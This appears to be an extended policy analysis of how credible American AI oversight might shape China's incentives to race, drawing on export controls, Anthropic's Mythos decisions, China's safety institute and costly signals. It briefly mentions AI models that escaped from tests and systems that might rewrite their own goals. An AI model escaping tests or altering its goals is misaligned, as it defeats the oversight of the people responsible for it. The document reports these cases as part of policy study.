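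| Credible oversight that also slows the United States (p = 0.2, d = 0.5) | 10 | 9 | Race |
| Credible oversight, but racing brings other gains (p = 0.2, g = 10) | 16 | 9 | Race |

If oversight slows American companies, they become easier to catch, so racing does more to prevent an American lead. Gains of 10 units in growth and prestige would lead China's leaders to race even if they were certain that the United States would never threaten them. Smaller gains can also lead them to race. With g = 4 and p = 0.2, racing is worth 10 units, which is still more than enough to justify it.

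Real leaders can choose how fast to go, and they don't make calculations like these. Qian argues that how large a lead Americans need over China depends more on how threatened they feel than on benchmarks. Chinese leaders may judge American intentions in much the same way, in which case a new American law would lower p only if it made them feel safer.

American institutions could also affect the leaders' estimate of a, the added risk of an accident. OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026. Six days later, the Chinese internet regulator Wang Lihong gave her warning about models that had escaped from tests, probably referring to cases like this one. If such reports led China's leaders to raise their estimate of a from 0.06 to 0.13, they would expect to lose 16 units by racing and would hold back even with p still at 0.5.

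American accident reports may be an easier way to influence China's leaders, who can learn from one without trusting an American president. Such a report also embarrasses the company it describes, so they have less reason to dismiss it as propaganda. But they could conclude that American companies are careless and that China would do better.

### Whether oversight would help China catch up

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price, and copy methods that others have already shown to work. The article therefore argues that opponents of stricter American rules are mostly wrong in their common assumption that Chinese companies would keep going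 at the same speed and eventually take the lead. That outcome would raise d, and with it China's reason to race.

ChinaTalk estimates that China's present lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if its laboratories couldn't use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that gap, though the evidence is scarce.

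The effect on d would depend on the kind of oversight. A limit on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts that it would erase the lead entirely. A rule that made companies hold back new models for safety testing might hardly change the gap. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from.

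Measures against distillation could weaken this argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If those safeguards last, Chinese companies will already have lost much of what they gain from American releases, so delaying the releases would slow them less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

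Release delays also have a drawback for the restraint promise. During the delay, an American company would have a model more capable than any that people in China could see or test. A Chinese leader might accept that the company was checking the model for safety and still worry about what the Pentagon was doing with it. The delay could leave d unchanged but raise p, unless outside inspectors had access to the model during those months.

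### Growth, prestige or fear

The reassurance argument holds only if China's leaders are racing or might start to. Much of the evidence suggests that they have wanted AI mainly for economic growth. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It wants AI to improve health care, manufacturing and agriculture, and to power robots and driverless vehicles. It also wants stronger armed forces, but Chinese officials have said less than Americans about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

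Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, went further in a 2025 article for The Wire China, writing that China did not appear to be racing to AGI at all. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its top leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Even after DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released models close to the American frontier, the government focused mainly on getting businesses to adopt AI.

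That article is more than a year old, and the evidence has become less clear. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, asked a dozen specialists about China's aims. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Chinese companies were more serious about AGI than most people believed, though he called himself an outlier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say AGI is their goal. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it.

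China's leaders may not share these companies' ambitions. Sheehan told Thompson that AI had become by far the technology the leadership cared about most, but that Xi saw it as a technology that would help many industries. In the United States, people treat each new result or accident as a clue to whether AGI is near. Sheehan says that China's political leaders, unlike American safety researchers, have not spent years being drawn to the conclusion that it is.

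Qian finds a similar difference among scientists. Many Americans imagine a sudden jump as AI software improves itself. Chinese researchers more often expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, a path that suits a country with many robot makers and too few advanced chips. People who expect slow progress have less reason to fear that an American company will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage.

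Prestige and influence matter too, though they are hard to separate from growth. In 2017, the government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders gained confidence and invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). In *China’s AI Strategy*, the scholar Di urges the government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

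China has already had some success in gaining foreign users and standing through its AI models. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face derive from Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. China's government would want to keep improving its models for these benefits even if it had nothing to fear from Washington.

China's leaders also have domestic reasons to be cautious. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that fears of mass unemployment have risen sharply over the past two years, among ordinary people and apparently among senior officials. Officials also worry about how this anxiety affects the public. In the illustration, these worries would raise c. Because they have nothing to do with the United States, a more cautious Chinese policy would not by itself show that American oversight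 had reassured China's leaders.

For the spread of AI through the economy, g is probably large enough that p hardly matters. That is not very alarming, because a factory using AI to inspect car parts does not threaten anyone's survival. The case is less clear for the most capable and dangerous systems. China's leaders support the companies that build them, but there is little sign of an all-out state effort to reach AGI first. If the leadership is not racing, American oversight might give it less reason to start.

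American officials could give China's leaders a reason to start racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if the United States loses to China in AI, it is "all over". Sheehan attributes this view to a belief that superintelligence would let China destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. He doubts this, and says that specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to accept. But a Chinese leader who accepted it would have to conclude that an American lead would put China in the same danger, and would have a strong reason to race unless he was very confident of American restraint.

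### Export controls and the case for distrust

In public, Chinese officials mainly express fear that the United States will hold back their country's development. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine run by the internet regulator. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian account of the reaction in Beijing, quotes his complaint that some countries use talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. He noted that both the Biden and Trump administrations had limited exports of important chips to China.

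Chen also takes the dangers of AI seriously. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that he listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. But his complaint about the United States was about chip restrictions already in place. A promise not to attack China with AI would not answer that complaint, since the United States could keep the promise and still restrict chips. Chinese officials may also fear that American AI could disarm China, but they would have good reason not to say so in public.

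Export controls complicate the argument that American institutions make promises believable. Presidents of both parties have kept the controls on advanced chips, and some members of Congress want to write tougher limits into law. The policy is fairly durable, but it is directed against China. Chinese leaders looking for reliable American policies can find these controls much more easily than any protection for themselves.

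A serious argument for the controls is that they could discourage China from racing. If they made it much harder for China to catch up, racing would do less to prevent an American lead. In the illustration, halving d from 0.3 to 0.15 would cut the value of racing to 7.5 units, and China's leaders would hold back even with p at 0.5. Chinese companies are short of chips, and RAND reports that they have to choose between making faster progress on models now and preparing for further sanctions.

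But China's leaders could respond by investing more in their own chips, as Chen says they have. That would gradually raise d again. It would also give the government an industry with a strong interest in further AI spending, which would increase g. The controls could therefore slow China for some years but leave its leaders more suspicious and more determined.

Distrust over chips has not made cooperation impossible. China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September even though US export controls remained in place. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep these controls out of such talks. They also warn against using the talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models, which Chinese officials would see as an attempt to weaken their industry on the pretext of safety.

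### The refusal to share Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This programme, Project Glasswing, grew to about 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank.

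Anthropic had reason to refuse. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and an American company could not easily know who else in China would use it. Triolo called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that this access should not be part of the talks, though they accept that such models might help Chinese institutions defend themselves.

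From Beijing's point of view, the same decision gave an American company and its partners early knowledge of weaknesses that might also exist in Chinese banks or power stations. Two months later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. An American could see both decisions as good oversight because they kept a dangerous tool away from possible attackers, while a Chinese official could see them as practice for keeping a decisive AI system in American hands.

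It is generally difficult to reassure a rival through oversight, because rules about who may use a dangerous model will usually exclude China, however well the United States enforces them. Rules that require a company to repair flaws it finds in widely used software, and to warn everyone affected, would protect Chinese users without giving them the model. Such rules would probably do more for American credibility in China than another limit on access.

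### How Beijing answered the call for a slowdown

Amodei's September essay was an unusually direct test of how Chinese officials respond when an American calls for restraint. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how he called for a slower pace but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

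Within days, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global AI governance, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". It and China Daily, another state newspaper, accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back and then write the world's safety rules without it.

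Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that these attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and other Americans talk about China, and only lightly about whether to slow down. They point out that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the party, the party will always focus on the attack.

Events earlier in the year support this reading. In June and July, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not publicly attack them. The comparison isn't perfect, because Amodei's essay contained a fuller plan and came shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi. Still, it suggests that his demands for a larger American lead caused much of the hostile reaction to the essay.

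The state media's treatment of American politics is more discouraging. By mid-September, Americans were openly arguing about Amodei's proposal. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected any moratorium on AI development and said that companies could regulate themselves. If open disagreement helps foreigners judge a government's promises, this debate should have helped them do so. Yet the experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that both camps really wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

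They had some grounds for this, since Amodei and Johnson both want the United States to stay ahead. But the two men disagree about whether companies should face outside checks, which matters a great deal for safety. The Global Times is a poor guide to Xi's private beliefs, and its writers would have little reason to praise American democracy even if they admired it. The article does show what Chinese media tell their readers about American oversight, and it would do nothing to lower p.

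Foreign analysts differ on how much agreement lies behind the official tone. Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of Guardian reporting, cites Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who thinks Beijing sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American lead. It also cites Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. The same week, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which added risks from autonomous agents and from AI that might one day improve itself.

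### Advisers and scholars

Outside official government statements, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in conversations that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slower pace as one response.

American institutions could help to answer Chinese doubts about motives. Amodei runs a company that could profit if the government restrained its competitors, so a Chinese reader has reason to suspect him. A court, a state auditor or a congressional committee that examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion would be more convincing, because it would not share his financial interest. Doubts about whether a slowdown could work are harder to answer this way, because they depend largely on whether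 each country could check what the other was doing.

Senior Chinese experts raised both issues at a forum in Hong Kong in December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said "development is paramount", but he accepted limits on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. He also called for companies to report incidents.

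Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. His colleague Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writes that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but that instability in one country could quickly spread to others. These scholars seem willing to discuss particular dangers with Americans, but not to let American executives decide how fast China should develop AI.

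The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, takes a similar position. In a May essay summarised by AI Safety in China, it argued that China and the United States need "constructive strategic stability" in AI and cited Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. Liu Chong, a CICIR scholar, has reportedly asked American companies to disclose the risks of their models first.

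The United States can meet a request for disclosure more easily than a demand for trust. American states already require some disclosure, although California keeps its incident reports confidential. If Congress required companies to publish more, Chinese experts would have better information, and companies could not legally stop providing it when it became inconvenient. Sheehan warns that leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume that it has sacrificed safety to win.

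This is better evidence about the safety promise than about restraint. Chinese advisers have engaged with American warnings about escaped agents and dangerous models. There is much less sign in the public debate that they think American courts or elections would protect China from a president who wanted to use AI against it. Advisers also do not make the final decisions, and those who talk to foreign researchers are probably more open to cooperation than colleagues who don't.

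### Officials with more to fear at home

The illustration treats China's leadership as one person with one set of interests. More speculatively, officials below the top might prefer a constrained American lead to a Chinese lead that left their own ruler unconstrained.

China's ruler needs generals and provincial party secretaries today, but AI could do their work. If China won the AI race, the ruler could dismiss or imprison them without losing much. If the United States won and its institutions worked, these officials might live in a less powerful country but keep their freedom, their families' money and perhaps their jobs.

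A Chinese official might compare his expected loss from abuse of AI by his own ruler, meaning the chance of abuse multiplied by what he would lose, with his expected loss from American abuse. American oversight matters to this comparison because it reduces the chance of American abuse. If he expected an American president to use AI without restraint, he would have much less reason to risk an American lead and would probably support his own government.

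He could act on this preference by asking for another round of tests, reporting an accident that a more ambitious colleague would hide, or telling his superiors that a crash programme would cost more than they expected. If a few officials in important positions did this, they might slow a dangerous project without openly opposing it.

The argument has several weaknesses. An American lead might not be mild for party officials, especially if Americans used it to bring down the party. Amodei's hope of using AI to weaken autocracies from within would give officials reason to expect that. Many officials are also patriots, or expect to rise with a successful leader. Those who fear their leader could take a less drastic step than accepting a foreign lead, by trying to keep military AI under the control of several senior people so that no one person could use it against the rest.

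Officials would also find it hard to act together. Each would risk his career by resisting, and the benefit would depend on whether others resisted too. Only two delegates voted against abolishing the presidential term limit in 2018. AI surveillance would make it more dangerous for officials to share their fears with each other.

There is very little evidence that anyone in the party thinks this way. Sheehan and Zhuang report private interest in slower development, but it comes from concern about frontier risks and does not imply a preference for American leadership. The case of Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, shows that a senior insider may turn to a rival government, but one defector is weak evidence about officials in general. People in China who hold such views would have strong reasons to hide them, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that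 no one holds them.

American policy should not depend on divisions between Chinese officials and their leader. If Washington openly tried to divide them, any official who argued for more safety testing could look disloyal. The people most likely to slow a dangerous project would then have to be more careful about giving their reasons.

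## How it could change the incentives of Chinese companies, scientists and regulators

Most people who work on AI in China make decisions such as whether to test a model for another month or copy a foreign rule into a Chinese standard, and will never have to choose between an American lead and a Chinese one. A good testing method is useful whoever invented it, so American oversight could influence these smaller decisions even if nobody involved trusts an American president.

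### What scientists can say to officials

A Chinese scientist who worries about dangerous AI has to persuade officials who mainly want growth. Some scientists are well placed to do this. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But an official can object that extra tests would slow China down while American companies raced ahead. The scientist could answer that objection if American companies had to run the same tests.

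Xiao made a similar point in September 2026, writing that laboratory heads in both countries were talking more openly about preparing for AGI. Xiao's examples were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai. The article first appeared in an American magazine, so it's only weak evidence of how scientists argue inside China, though Xiao's centre at Tsinghua also published it in Chinese. American campaigners use the same argument in reverse, by pointing to China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for example, collects Chinese scientists' warnings about human extinction.

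An official who wanted fewer tests could also point to the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded leading developers on safety, and its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

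Laws make a better example because companies can't drop them so easily. The four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical limits or truly independent audits.

Scientists also influence one another directly. In May 2023, Chinese academics and executives signed an American non-profit's statement that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Yao helps convene a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued similar warnings. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reported that 16 Chinese scientific associations called for a global framework for AI in April 2026. These contacts depend more on invitations and permission to travel than on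 American courts or laws.

### Staying or leaving

If American laboratories had to answer to outside inspectors, some Chinese researchers who can't make their own laboratories more careful might prefer to work there. Chinese laboratories might become more careful in order to keep them. But if cautious researchers left, fewer people would be arguing for caution inside China.

The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%, according to MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference. Most leading Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, a follow-up by Sheehan and colleagues found. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States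 from all countries had fallen by 89% since 2017.

None of these figures shows that oversight affects where scientists choose to work. Pay, visas and the fact that Chinese laboratories have improved are likelier to explain their choices. In September 2025, for example, the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main skilled-worker visa.

China also makes leaving harder. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Around the same time, some DeepSeek employees reportedly gave up their passports. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, adds that the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving China while investigating the company's sale to Meta. Such limits also keep people from foreign meetings where they might hear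 about safety methods.

### How China got a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best-documented case of foreign influence on Chinese AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed its history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese media and party documents.

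| Date | Event | Where the push came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms call for AI to stay under human control | China |
| November 2023 | China joins a summit at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Britain, United States |
| June 2024 | Chinese experts at a Beijing conference welcome the idea of a Chinese institute | China, after comments by Max Tegmark |
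| July 2024 | Party leaders call for an AI safety supervision system | China |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches beside a summit in Paris | China, at a French event |

Some Chinese experts had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, but until the Beijing conference there was no clear sign that China would create an institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute, and several websites claimed to represent it. With a network, the government did not have to choose a winner. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

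Domestic concern explains why people in China were ready to build such a body, but the example of other countries explains much better why they built this one when they did. CnAISDA's website was in English only, and its main job was to represent China abroad. The American and British institutes tested models, but CnAISDA had no apparent staff or budget of its own. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as a bid for a seat in the international network of safety institutes, which had initially left China out. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

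It is harder to give the United States special credit. The American institute was one of the first two, but the British government organised the Bletchley summit and invited China despite considerable controversy. CnAISDA's design is closer to that of the networks in Canada, France and India.

CnAISDA's founders could adapt a kind of institution they had seen abroad without finding American oversight credible. CnAISDA therefore offers little support for the claim that American credibility changes incentives in China.

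### When Washington turned away from safety

2025 was a rough test of how much Chinese safety work depended on the American example. On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled President Biden's main order on AI. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The director of the American AI Safety Institute resigned, and in June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions.

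Chinese officials did not follow Washington's lead. At Davos in January, one of China's seven top leaders had warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July, Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*). In September, the country's most influential AI standards body published the second version of its safety framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that the new version showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

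This suggests that Chinese interest in AI safety did not depend on support from the White House. But Washington's retreat gave China a chance to present itself as the more responsible power, so Chinese officials had a diplomatic reason to talk about safety even if their concern had not grown. American companies and states also kept producing examples for Chinese experts to cite.

Practical progress was slower. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff in autumn 2025. By July 2026 it was running a closed workshop for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain and the United States. Yao presented his team's work on automated safety tests at the workshop, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

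By then, the two governments had agreed to resume official talks on AI after a two-year gap. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* connects Anthropic's Mythos model with the return of AI safety to their agenda. A dangerous American model may therefore have done more than any American law to revive the subject.

### Companies and their customers

Chinese companies have a commercial reason to care what foreigners think. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say they heard at China's main AI conference in July that chatbots and other text services earn little inside China, so a growing share of AI companies' revenue comes from abroad. They also heard that firms planning to expand overseas often resist government attempts to buy shares in them, because state ownership could put off foreign customers.

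Customers could have a similar influence on safety. Suppose a company makes $500 million a year in profit from foreign customers, and a serious testing programme would cost $20 million. The programme would pay for itself if it kept customers who provided more than 4% of that profit. American rules could make customers insist on testing, for example by requiring hospitals to buy only independently audited AI systems.

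Open-weight models weaken this incentive. Users who run a downloaded model on their own computers pay the developer nothing, so the developer loses no revenue if they switch to a safer model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users liked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many tasks. Users who accept less than the best performance to save money may not pay extra for safety either.

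Open release also brings prestige and political approval. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard. The next day, Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), though he also warned about AI's risks. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that Chinese officials did not see open distribution of K3 as an unacceptable risk, and notes that such models may improve China's image among people who build on them.

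Chinese companies have made safety promises anyway. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish plans stating what level of risk would make them act. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the pledge as a British and South Korean attempt to build consensus through the industry. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the first Chinese company to sign, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in early 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a closely similar domestic pledge. A slightly stronger version followed in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it.

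AI Frontiers reported that, by that autumn, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did more than most companies. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software made by the British safety institute.

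Buyers can learn less from some other Chinese tests. In 2025, a research institute under the industry ministry tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute anonymized most of the results it reported. Customers could not tell which model was safest, so its developer gained little from having made it.

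More recent steps look more practical. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyber attacks. The Kimi curbs came about three months after the British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills. They may be the closest American oversight has come to changing a Chinese company's product. But China was introducing export controls on AI models at about the same time, so Moonshot may have been responding to Beijing.

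Graylin and colleagues' contacts said that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal duty, not a research priority, which would fit with pressure from Beijing. Some argued that American chip controls make matters worse because a laboratory short of computing power will cut back on testing. This argument favors companies that want more chips, but it could still be true.

### Ministries competing for a role

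If companies do what regulators require, American oversight may influence them mainly through Chinese rules. A foreign precedent saves regulators work and helps them show that a proposal is normal. An official from China's cybersecurity emergency centre said that the 2025 safety framework was in line with global trends in AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Foreign praise is useful too, and China Daily reported that an international scientific report on AI safety had highlighted the framework and the 17-company pledge.

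Regulators also want authority over AI policy, which the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the science, industry and foreign ministries share. A technical group on AI safety standards reflects this division. AI Safety in China reports that the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group and that its four vice-chairs come from different state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, the chair suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. If American testers agreed, the Chinese body that ran the tests would probably become more important at home.

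The United States can affect this rivalry by choosing whom to talk to. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies had only supporting roles at the previous official AI talks, in 2024. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped arrange the new dialogue, reportedly with a Chinese vice minister of finance. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan thinks this could give the finance ministry a coordinating role even though it has little direct involvement in AI policy.

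A ministry that gains a role this way may not be able to do much with it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can test models, set limits and follow through, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". It describes a similar problem in Washington, where much of the bureaucratic leadership changes every four years.

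Agencies can also take up foreign ideas without giving them much priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but called this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

### Local leaders and growth

Local Chinese leaders have the least to gain from American oversight. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors assess local leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A new AI company can help with the first three within a few years, while a leader who prevents an accident has no visible result to report. Local governments therefore offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials.

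Concern for stability could encourage caution, but mainly after something has gone wrong. A speaker in the talk *AI Policy in China* identified six provincial-level policies on large models or AGI. They included provisions on safety testing but mainly aimed to promote development. Beijing has sometimes tried policies locally before adopting them nationally, so a province that tested models well could still have some influence on national policy.

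China's efforts to reduce air pollution suggest that central inspections would change local behaviour. Some local governments protected polluting factories by under-reporting emissions, and this became harder when the central government sent its own inspectors. American accident reports might help persuade Beijing to send inspectors to AI laboratories, but they give a provincial governor little reason to request inspections.

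### A public with little influence

American politicians respond to AI accidents partly because voters worry about them. Chinese leaders face much less such pressure. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Wang reports that 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

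The Chinese results in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) are more mixed than this suggests:

| View of respondents in China | Share |
|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 10% |
| Concerned about negative outcomes | 67% |
| AI needs regulation | 63% |
| Current safeguards are sufficient | 69% |
| Aware of AI regulations and policies in China | 49% |
| Want laws and action against AI-generated misinformation | 86% |

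Most respondents wanted regulation and thought they already had enough protection. But only about half knew of any Chinese rules, so many of them must have trusted safeguards they knew nothing about. The survey also took place before the OpenClaw warnings of 2026 and most of the recent rise in anxiety about jobs.

Wang warns against treating public calm as consent. Censors remove criticism that the party dislikes, and the authorities suspended the social media account of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor, after she criticised surveillance. People can complain about scams or lost jobs, but China has no independent unions or digital rights groups that could turn complaints into a campaign. A Chinese parent who read about an American lawsuit over a chatbot and agreed with it would find it very hard to organise other parents.

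### When American approval is a liability

American support can also harm the people it is meant to help. If American officials demand a safety rule while restricting China's access to chips, a Chinese scientist who proposes the same rule may seem to be helping a rival. The founders of CnAISDA seem to have been careful about how they would look in China. The organization's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became its main public champion, used an article about its launch to defend open-source AI, where Chinese companies are strong.

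A month after that launch, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's founding members, on its export blacklist. AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage researchers from talking, although it did not forbid them to. The blacklisting also gave Chinese sceptics an obvious counterexample to the claim that working with foreigners on safety would earn American goodwill.

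The harm probably comes more from American demands than from American evidence. Xiao cited Hassabis openly, and China's safety institutions grew while relations were poor. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Several suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. American testers could publish their methods and let governments that arouse less suspicion promote them. Singapore, for example, has already worked with the Beijing Academy on probing AI systems for weaknesses.

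## Commitments a rival could check

China's leaders have little reason to trust an American promise of restraint. The United States would have to make a promise that it would suffer for breaking, or one that Chinese officials could check for themselves. Some options need only a president's decision, while others depend on technology that nobody has built. All of them face the power shift problem, because penalties that matter to the United States today may not deter it once it is stronger, and the type shift problem, because a later government may want different things.

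### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act that shows a government's intentions, or changes its incentives, because it carries a cost. Patell and Guest describe four kinds, which differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects the size of that cost.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does later behaviour change it? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
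| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a promise-breaker pays | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The government builds an expensive centre where foreigners can test American models |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The government pays the centre's running costs every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: good behaviour recovers it | The government places AI chips abroad and loses them if it attacks |

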